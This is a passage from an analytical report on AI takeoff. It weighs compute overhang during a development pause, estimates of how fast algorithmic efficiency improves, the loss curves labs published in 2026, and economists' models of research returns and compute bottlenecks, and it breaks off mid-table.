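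The world's stock of AI computing power would keep growing during a pause even if spending fell sharply. It roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the stock at the end of that year was new. If chips keep improving by 49% a year and few wear out, its growth over a two-year pause depends on spending as follows.

| Annual spending on chips during the pause | Growth of the world's stock in two years |
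|---|---|
| Same as before | 3.5× |
| Half | 2.2× |
| A tenth | 1.2× |

If spending halved, the stock would grow by 0.17 OOMs a year, the low rate in the earlier table. The hardware part of the overhang would nearly disappear only if spending on chips of all kinds collapsed, falling by much more than the loss of training spending alone. These chips would already be in data centres, so a lab could rent them much faster than it could build its own.

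Some proposals would slow AI down while keeping AI chips in use. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that labs move compute from capability research to serving customers and safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, capability research falls from 64% of a lab's compute to 19%. If the limit suddenly ended, that lab could more than triple its compute for capability research within days, even without buying new chips.

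### Whether racing ahead avoids the leap

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that because a pause would store up hardware, it might be safer to keep AI using as much of the available hardware as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say that training itself can leave an overhang, and that an AI that needs much of the world's computing power could discover algorithms and chip designs that soon let thousands of faster systems run. They think racing would bring these dangers sooner, before anyone knows how to make AI safe, and note that Altman went on to build far more hardware.

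A fast catch-up also doesn't necessarily make a pause harmful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a lab that stays exposed to the risks of its existing AI model during a pause, then resumes with more compute and spends less time at each later, more dangerous stage. If the pause starts within about the first 13 months, the time saved later reduces risk by more than the waiting adds, even if nobody learns more about safety during the pause. A later pause increases the risk. These results assume that the risk of moving from one stage to the next rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, a rapid catch-up could make even an early pause dangerous.

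## How fast AI software becomes more efficient

How much capability builds up during a pause and how a software intelligence explosion unfolds both depend mainly on how fast AI software improves. Published estimates of this rate range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. They differ partly because of measurement error and partly because they measure different things, such as the compute it takes to train a model or the price of running one. Some of the measured progress may have depended on training runs getting bigger every year. If so, progress would slow once hardware stopped growing.

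### How researchers measure it

To measure the efficiency of an algorithm, researchers pick a level of performance and compare how much compute the old and new methods need to reach it. If the old method needs 100 units and the new one needs 10, the *compute-equivalent gain* is ten. "Algorithm" here includes the design of the network, the training procedure and often the choice of training data.

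Hernandez and Brown found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that by 2019 researchers could match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, with 44 times less compute, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated faster progress in image recognition, with compute requirements halving every nine months, or falling 2.5-fold a year, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023).

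*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. But developers with better methods often use more compute as well, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might cut the total gain by a factor of ten.

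Another way to measure efficiency gains is to retrain old designs and compare them directly with new ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this on a small scale and extrapolated to 2023 training runs. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year.

All of these estimates concern training. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of running models. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate what each model cost to run on a benchmark, and found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate the contribution of software, they looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition keeps profit margins low. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3-fold a year. Tadepalli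 uses their figure of 3.22-fold a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75) for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This figure includes the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. If those contributed as much as they did in *The Price of Progress*, software improvements alone would reduce the cost about 4- to 8-fold a year.

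| Estimate | Design | Period | Annual factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute to match AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | None |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute for image recognition | Up to 2022 | 2.5× | Not shown |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model of 230 language models | 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× (95%) |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Old designs retrained, then extrapolated | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× (one input varied by 25%) |
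| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Price of a fixed score, without hardware and margins | 2024–2025 | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |
| Epoch AI | Cost of a fixed score, all causes | Up to 2026 | 13× | Not shown |

The software estimates are closer together than the range from 3 to 60 suggests. Four of the five are between 2 and 3.3, and their intervals overlap.

### Why the rates differ

The compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it don't have to fall together. A developer can train a small model on far more data than usual, which wastes training compute but produces a model that takes less compute to run. The number of artificial researchers that existing chips could support depends on running efficiency. If it improves 3.2-fold in a year, the 20 million artificial researchers that OpenAI's chips could run would become 64 million, or 31 million and 135 million at the ends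 of the interval. Training efficiency matters more for the ability of the next model. Tadepalli considers running efficiency the ideal measure for an intelligence explosion, but gives the price estimate only half the weight and divides the rest equally among three other measures.

The estimated rate depends even more on the level of performance. In *The Price of Progress*, the price of reaching the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The first model to reach a new level is often large and expensive, which leaves a lot of room for savings. In an extreme case from Epoch AI, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Measuring only the newest abilities would therefore give a much higher rate than keeping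 AlexNet's performance as the target for seven years.

These rates also describe how quickly existing abilities become cheaper, whereas a jump in capability requires new abilities. Labs have spent their savings on better performance, and Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a constant price improved only about half as fast as the best scores overall.

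### Gains that appear only at large scale

Experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggest that the gains from the most important algorithmic improvements vary with model size. Most forecasts instead treat an algorithm's gain as a fixed multiplier, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small model is assumed to do the same for a large one.

In experiments, most small changes to the training of language models, such as new activation functions and optimisers, improved efficiency less than twofold. Multiplying their separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an old design, but because the changes overlapped, a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient. Both figures are far below 22,000.

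They then trained two designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. One was the LSTM, the standard design for language before 2017, which reads text in order and carries along a compressed memory of what came before. The other was the transformer, which can look back at any earlier part of the text directly. They measured the *loss*, which is lower the better a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. For both designs it followed a power law:

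L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, A is a constant for each design, and 1.9 is the lowest loss any model can reach, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. At equal loss, the transformer's advantage is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the advantage by about 1.9. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a loss that small models can reach and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss.

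When the results are extrapolated to the compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the switch to an early kind of transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain. A second gain that depends on scale came from a better rule for dividing compute between network size and the amount of data. The 2020 rule gave large networks too little data, and correcting this was worth 3.7-fold at 2023 scale. Together the two improvements account for a 1,309-fold gain. Dividing the 3,360-fold total by 1,309 leaves a factor of only 2.6 for all other improvements over 11 years, or about 9% a year. Hernandez and Brown suggested in 2020 that a doubling every five years, or 15% a year, would be a clear sign that algorithmic progress had slowed.

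Training budgets grew about fourfold a year over this period, so a gain that depended on compute looked like steady progress over time. Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Modern "mixture-of-experts" transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold. Some of the measured progress is therefore a widening lead over LSTMs, which hardly anyone still uses.

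The figure of 2.6 is uncertain because it comes from tiny models and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the small-scale results unchanged, the total gain would be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, although most of it would still depend on scale. Ho and colleagues also estimated a 22,000-fold gain, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for only 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Some of that factor might come from better data, which their experiments didn't test. Even if all of it came from improvements that work equally well at any scale, the part of the gain that doesn't depend on scale would be 17-fold over 11 years, or 29% a year, which is still far below the usual estimates.

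### What this means with hardware held fixed

Software could still improve by more than 9% a year after compute stopped growing, because a lab with a large but fixed stock of chips gets the full benefit of a new model design at that scale. If everyone had still been using LSTMs in 2023, a lab that discovered the transformer could have cut its training compute several hundredfold without buying more chips.

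If the lab's hardware were fixed, the gains from old ideas would stop growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that switching to the transformer improved efficiency about 77-fold at the compute of 2017 and at least 352-fold at the compute of 2023. Larger training runs therefore added a more than fourfold gain without any new idea. All further progress at the lab would have to come from new ideas, and in this reconstruction only two ideas accounted for most of the gains over 11 years. The dependence of gains on scale therefore lowers the average rate of progress on fixed hardware, but it might also make progress less even, with long periods of small improvements and an occasional sudden jump in capability.

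Such ideas would also be harder to find. A design whose advantage grows with scale may look no better than the old one in a small test, or even worse, so researchers have to try it in large models to learn how much it helps. A lab with fixed hardware can run only a few experiments of that size. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that algorithmic progress might be much slower if training runs couldn't grow, but counts METR's recent judgement that it could foresee no bottlenecks as evidence against this.

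One recent result suggests that large efficiency gains are possible without large training runs. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. That amount of compute costs about $500,000 and is roughly half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. With ten times as much, Magic's model predicted text better than every public open base model. Magic achieved these gains at a scale that was already affordable six years ago, which is hard to reconcile with 9% a year. The results don't show how much compute Magic needed to discover its methods, and the comparison is with open-weight models, whose training methods may be behind those of the leading labs.

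If a pause capped the size of training runs, scale dependence would shrink the efficiency gain that builds up during the pause. At 9% a year, algorithms add 0.04 OOMs annually, compared with 0.24 in the lower rows of the earlier estimates. After two years, software would be 1.2 times as efficient as at the start, instead of three times. The cap might also hide some progress, since researchers could find a design during the pause but see its full value only in the first large run afterward.

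### The loss data of 2026

Labs used to keep their loss figures secret, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that loss is the best way to follow progress in *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

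*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Loss falls when a lab uses more compute, better data or better algorithms, and the published curve doesn't separate them, so a sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean that algorithms now improve seven times as fast. At the slow period's rate of 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, yet the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered it by 0.08. OpenAI's later models must therefore have made little progress on this measure for years after GPT-4.

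In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an explanation for the steep part of the curve. gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its problems, applied the research that had piled up, and used a compute overhang in a few larger runs. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but thinks other explanations should have to be better. If the explanation is right, the curve is steep because OpenAI is using up a small overhang, and it should flatten once OpenAI has caught up.

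Anthropic's data give some reason to doubt that this is the full explanation. In December its chief science officer published the company's loss curve in reply. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the curve shows a sharp drop in loss for an unreleased model from November. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. So at least one lab made rapid progress without enormous training runs, which suggests better methods or data. But a single sharp drop is weak evidence of how fast efficiency improves over several years.

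Converting loss into efficiency also requires knowing the floor, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell what it is for OpenAI's code. On a standard curve for transformers, which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues also use, the compute needed to reach a loss L is proportional to (L − floor)^(−6.5). The exponent comes from web text, so it gives only a rough idea of how much the floor matters when loss improves from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76.

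| Assumed floor | Gain in effective compute from 0.91 to 0.76 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3× |
| 0.5 | 19× |
| 0.6 | 74× |

Each of these gains would reflect both larger training runs and better software. If the floor on loss is high, a small drop in loss represents a lot of progress, and the acceleration since February would look even greater in effective compute than in loss.

Loss separates pretraining from later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and error. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. Ho and Berg estimated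 in 2025 that the move to reasoning models like o3 was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models also cost much more to run.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) measures how much models improve without a reduction in loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with equally good base models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). About half of the progress therefore came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov warns that this may not hold for the leading closed models.

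Capability indices haven't shown the same break in trend as OpenAI's loss. METR offered a hypothesis to explain this on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how well they use several output tokens, as when they work through a problem step by step, while loss measures only how well they predict the next token. Until someone tests this, the faster improvement in loss is weak evidence that capability per unit of compute is also growing faster.

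### Gains after one and three years

Modest differences in the annual rate compound into large ones. The table starts with the improvements that don't depend on scale and ends with the highest rate cited in *The Closing Window*.

| Annual rate | Where it comes from | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09× | Retrained designs, only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09× | 1.3× |
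| 2.1× | Retrained designs, all gains | 2.1× | 9× |
| 2.8× | Statistical model of language models | 2.8× | 23× |
| 3.2× | Prices, without hardware and margins | 3.2× | 33× |
| 13× | Cost of a benchmark score, all causes | 13× | 2,200× |
| 60× | Highest published estimate | 60× | 216,000× |

The lowest and highest rates differ by more than five orders of magnitude after three years. The top two rates are unreliable for estimating a jump on fixed hardware, since the 13-fold figure includes cheaper chips and nobody has seen 60-fold progress continue for three years. But even the rates from 1.09 to 3.2 give very different results. If automated research made ten years of progress at the old pace in one year, software would become 2.4 times as efficient at the lowest rate and about 33,000 times as efficient at 2.8-fold a year. Whether research could sustain that pace depends on how quickly new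 ideas become harder to find.

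## Whether research gains outpace rising difficulty

Once AI systems do all the research, each software improvement adds to the research capacity available for the next one. But researchers usually find the easier ideas first, so the next improvement also takes more work. Progress accelerates only if research capacity grows faster than the work each improvement takes.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses a toy model to compare research gains with rising difficulty. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes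 only 50% more papers than the last, two researchers write the three papers for the second doubling in 1.5 months, and each later doubling takes 75% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months. In the intermediate case, where the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time, every doubling takes two months.

### Where the threshold comes from

Chan and colleagues describe the same contest with an equation that economists have used since 1995 to model how research raises productivity:

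dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and E is the effective amount of research labour. As before, λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

g = A^(−β) × E^λ

With β at 0.5 and a fixed number of researchers, a fourfold improvement in software would halve the growth rate.

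While people do the research, E grows because labs hire more of them. After full automation, the number of AI researchers that the chips can run rises in proportion to the software's efficiency, so E = kA, where k is a constant that depends on the chips. Putting this into the equation gives

g = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. It stays the same if they are equal and falls if λ is smaller. Forecasters usually express the comparison as the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, so the threshold is r = 1. In the toy model, λ is 1, the fading path has an r of 0.63, and the accelerating path has an r of 1.71.

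The ratio is useful because researchers can estimate it before AI automates anything. If software grows at a steady rate, g is constant, so A^β must grow as fast as E^λ. Software's growth rate is then r times the growth rate of research effort. For example, if research effort doubles every 18 months and software doubles every 12 months, r is 1.5. After automation, every doubling of software also doubles research effort. If r is above 1, that is more effort than software needs to keep growing at its old pace, so growth speeds up. Forethought calculates that even with an r of 0.7, software could become about 30 times better in under a year if the first doubling after automation took a month and each later one took 35% longer than the last.

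The assumption that E is proportional to A works best if A measures how efficiently AI systems run. Existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, and a lab that trains more efficiently usually gets a more capable model rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that such gains raise the effective number of researchers in proportion, but call this potentially questionable. Tadepalli replaces the proportionality with an exponent, η, that measures how strongly better technology raises the efficiency of AI research. The condition for efficiency is then λη > β. If η is 0.7, λ/β has to exceed 1.43.

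The loop is also weaker while people still do part of the research, because a 1% improvement in AI then raises total research effort by less than 1%. If r is 1.4, that improvement would have to raise effort by at least about 0.7% for progress to keep accelerating on its own. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) multiply the strengths of the links in each loop in this way in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

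### Estimates from AI and other software

Chan and colleagues rely mainly on Ho and Whitfill's 2025 estimates for three fields of AI: image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of papers in each field and compared it with published estimates of how fast the field's software improved. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

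They took their method from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). It starts with very wide distributions for λ and β, then gives more weight to values that fit the data. The starting distributions imply a 90% probability that r is between 0.03 and 37. For image recognition, Erdil and colleagues narrowed this range to between 0.8 and 2.4. They used a single growth rate for the whole decade, so they could not check whether the equation fits the field at all. They therefore warn that even their intervals understate the uncertainty.

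| Field | Central r, Erdil and colleagues | 90% interval, Erdil and colleagues | 90% interval, Ho and Whitfill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models | No estimate | No estimate | 1.07–3.21 |
| Logic solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | No estimate |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | No estimate |
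| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | About 0.6–1.1 | No estimate |

Language models are the only AI field in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. The high figure for logic solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, is less certain than it looks. Erdil and colleagues estimated the rate of progress by combining a paper's remark that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

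The data on chess are much better. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has about 250 published strength ratings from 2013 to 2024, along with daily counts of the tests its developers ran. Erdil and colleagues converted the ratings into efficiency, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%, so dividing the growth rates gives an r of 2.4. The full model, fitted to all the data, gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The simple ratio is reliable only if growth is steady, and Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when it began to evaluate positions with a small neural network.

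A threefold error of this kind would change the conclusion for every AI field in the table. Nobody can rule out such an error in these fields, because each has only one growth rate and no detailed series to fit. The chess result is also limited, because it measures research effort by computer tests rather than people, and its estimate of r is only slightly more than one standard error from 1.

Forethought estimates r for algorithms in general by dividing their rate of improvement by the growth rate of the number of people in the field. The median family of algorithms improved 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. Forethought advises treating this figure with particular caution.

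Software may still have better returns than most kinds of research. Erdil and colleagues estimate an r of about 0.25 for the American economy as a whole. But their data on the economy don't establish that more research made productivity grow faster, since a model in which research has no effect fits almost as well.

### Which way the estimates could be wrong

Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate of r for language models, measuring research effort by OpenAI's own resources instead of by the number of papers. From 2022 to 2025, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They give compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software became about three times as efficient each year, so r is about 0.95. Counting papers gives an r about twice as high for language models.

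Neither measure covers everyone who contributed. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and came largely from work on image recognition. A count of language papers leaves that work out. If the missing research grew more slowly than the research that was counted, total effort also grew more slowly than the measure shows, and the true r is higher than the estimate; it is lower if the missing research grew faster.

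Ho and Whitfill think academic research probably grew more slowly than the labs did, which would make the estimate of 0.95 for r too low. If total effort including academia grew only 2.2-fold a year, r would be 1.4. Erdil and colleagues point out that narrow measures often grow faster than broad ones in a new field, because they start from almost nothing. An analyst who counts only specialists may therefore underestimate r.

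Paper counts are also an imperfect measure of research effort. If researchers publish more papers per person over time, the count overstates the growth of effort, and the estimate of r is too low. The opposite happens if more of the work moves into companies that don't publish. Effort may also follow progress instead of causing it, since people and money move into fields that seem promising. Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for this, and it could bias the estimate in either direction.

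Growing compute has a clearer effect, and probably makes r look too high. All the data come from a period when labs could run more and larger experiments each year, so part of the progress that analysts credit to researchers, including gains that appear only at large scale, may have come from hardware.

Other omissions probably make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only pretraining, so they leave out improvements in fine-tuning and in tools for AI agents. They may also understate the value of smarter researchers, as Chan and colleagues note, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

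### From 1.4 up to 4 and down to 1.2

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, tries to correct for several of these problems. It starts from the 1.4 for image recognition and adjusts it five times.

The first two adjustments raise r. The first accounts for the more capable model a lab can train when it doubles its training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden treat this improvement as worth 2 doublings of the number of researchers, a value between estimates of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. This raises r to 2.8. The second adjustment, for better fine-tuning, prompting and agent tools, raises it to about 4.

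The other three adjustments lower the estimate. Davidson and Houlden take off a quarter because the compute for experiments would no longer grow. They then multiply the result by 9/16 because the scale of the hardware would also be fixed. That fraction comes from image recognition, where efficiency doubled every nine months when researchers compared models of many sizes, but only every 16 months when they kept to AlexNet's level of performance. Finally, they take off another 30% because they expect returns to get worse before AI takes over the research. They assume that software is ten orders of magnitude from its effective limits, that r falls evenly to zero on the way there, and that software advances by three orders of magnitude by 2030.

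The last column shows what the final r would be if they skipped one adjustment and kept the other four.

| Adjustment | Factor | r afterwards | Final r without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable models | 2 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Improvements after pretraining | 1.45 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Fixed compute for experiments | 0.75 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Fixed scale of hardware | 0.56 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

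Without either of the upward adjustments, progress would fade instead of accelerating. The conclusion is also sensitive to much smaller changes. If more capable models are worth 1.7 doublings, as the experiments suggest, instead of 2, the final r is 1.02. If they are worth 2.5 doublings, it is 1.5.

The factor for fixed hardware is also hard to defend for language models. When Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained old designs, the gains that didn't depend on scale were at most 29% a year, while the usual estimate is 2.8-fold. This suggests a factor of about 0.25 instead of 0.56, which would cut the final r to about 0.5. Magic's large gains with a modest amount of compute are evidence for a higher factor.

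Even if all five factors were exactly right, the starting figure would still be uncertain. Its 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4 gives a range of about 0.7 to 2.1 for the final r. Davidson and Houlden use a wider range, 0.4 to 3.6, and assign equal probability to equal ratios, so r is as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. Under this distribution, the probability that progress accelerates at first is about 60%.

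In an appendix, Forethought checks whether r could exceed 1 without the speculative conversion of capability into numbers of researchers, counting only reductions in the cost of running AI. Gains in training efficiency reduce running costs by less than they reduce training costs, which lowers r from 1.4 to about 1. Techniques such as compressing finished models raise it to between 1 and 2. Forethought concludes that r is still fairly likely to be above 1, but the appendix omits all three downward adjustments made in the main estimate. Including them would lower the range to about 0.3 to 0.6. The case for acceleration on fixed hardware therefore relies heavily on AI systems becoming better at research, as well as cheaper to run.

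### How fast progress accelerates

Each time software doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β). The speed of the acceleration therefore depends on the difference between λ and β, while r is their ratio, so the acceleration can be slow even when r is above 1.

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates over the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software therefore makes progress 1.31 times as fast (2^0.39), so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Software has to double 8.5 times (log₂(10)/0.39) for progress to become ten times as fast.

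They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does today. Rounding up to nine doublings, they calculate that the tenfold pace arrives after

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. But extending the same sum to infinitely many doublings gives only about 19 months, so in the model, software becomes infinitely good two months after progress reaches the tenfold pace. The model's last few months therefore can't be realistic.

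Davidson and Houlden's median values lead to a very different path. Their λ is 0.6, but they halve it to 0.3 because they attribute only half of software progress to research labour and hold the other input, compute, fixed. Their β is 0.25. The difference is 0.05, so each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, and progress would become ten times faster only after 66 doublings. Those doublings would improve software by 20 orders of magnitude, but they think it could improve by only 6 to 16 after full automation. In their simulation, r also falls as software approaches its limits, and at these values it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. Any large jump at these values would therefore have to come mostly from the initial speed-up, when AI first takes over the research.

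A third set of values comes from *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy. It takes an r of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues' work and assumes a λ of 0.4, which makes β 0.32. *GATE* treats β as uncertain by about an order of magnitude. If λ stays at 0.4 and β ranges from 0.1 to 1, r ranges from 4 down to 0.4.

| Values from | λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Software improvement before the pace is tenfold |
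|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 2.6 OOMs |
| *GATE* | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 95% | 12.5 OOMs |
| Forethought | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 97% | 20 OOMs |
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 106% | Never |

The first three rows have similar values of r but very different values of λ. Because λ − β = λ × (1 − 1/r), we can separate the effects of λ and r. From Chan and colleagues' values to Forethought's, the change in λ slows the acceleration 4.7-fold, while the change in r slows it only 1.7-fold.

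λ is even harder to estimate from the data than r. When research effort and software both grow exponentially, researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β but learn almost nothing about either one alone. For image recognition, the top of Erdil and colleagues' 90% interval for r is about three times the bottom. Their interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0, a factor of about 20. They found the same problem in 67 years of data on the American economy. Research and productivity rose together so closely that the 67 data points were only about as useful as three for separating λ from β.

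Because the data contain so little information, the estimate of λ depends a lot on the analysts' prior distribution. A λ of 1.40 is also implausibly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though some of them would duplicate each other's work. Lowering λ while keeping r at 1.39 gives the following times to reach a tenfold pace.

| λ | First doubling takes 4.5 months | First doubling takes 8 months |
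|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 17 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.0 | 23 months | 3.4 years |
| 0.6 | 3.1 years | 5.5 years |
| 0.3 | 6 years | 10.7 years |

The second column uses the eight-month doubling time that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for language models up to 2023. A doubling every 4.5 months means more than sixfold progress a year, faster than any of the software-only averages in the previous section. However, all the times in the table assume that research starts at the human pace. If millions of artificial researchers made progress eight times as fast from the first day, every time would be an eighth as long, and even the slowest path would reach ten times its starting pace in about 16 months.

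## How far scarce compute and unautomated tasks limit the jump

The estimates of r in the previous section mostly treat research labour as the only input to AI research. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a lab can copy an artificial researcher much faster than it can get another chip. If AI can do only part of the research, people must still do the rest at human speed. Either limit could reduce an explosion to a modest speed-up, even if r is well above 1.

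### How well labour can replace compute

Economists often combine two inputs with a formula in which the *elasticity of substitution* is constant:

F = (w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

F is research effort, K is experiment compute (the compute researchers use to test ideas), and L is research labour from both people and AI systems. The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters. If K and L both equal 1 today, F also equals 1.

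The exponent ρ comes from the elasticity of substitution, σ, through σ = 1/(1 − ρ). A high σ means that labour can easily replace compute. There are three cases:

- If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute, so effort can grow without limit on fixed hardware.
- If σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^w × L^(1−w). More labour always helps, but less and less. With equal weights, 100 times the labour gives ten times the effort.
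- If σ is below 1, effort can't rise above a fixed ceiling, however much labour the lab adds.

The ceiling follows from the formula. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With K still at 1, only w remains inside the brackets:

ceiling = w^(1/ρ)

With equal weights and a σ of 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. The table gives the pace of research relative to today's, assuming the pace rises in proportion to effort. A lab of 10,000 people would get the 2,000-fold increase in labour by adding 20 million artificial researchers.

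| σ | ρ | Pace with 2,000 times the labour, equal weights | Ceiling, equal weights | Ceiling, compute weight of two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45× | None | None |
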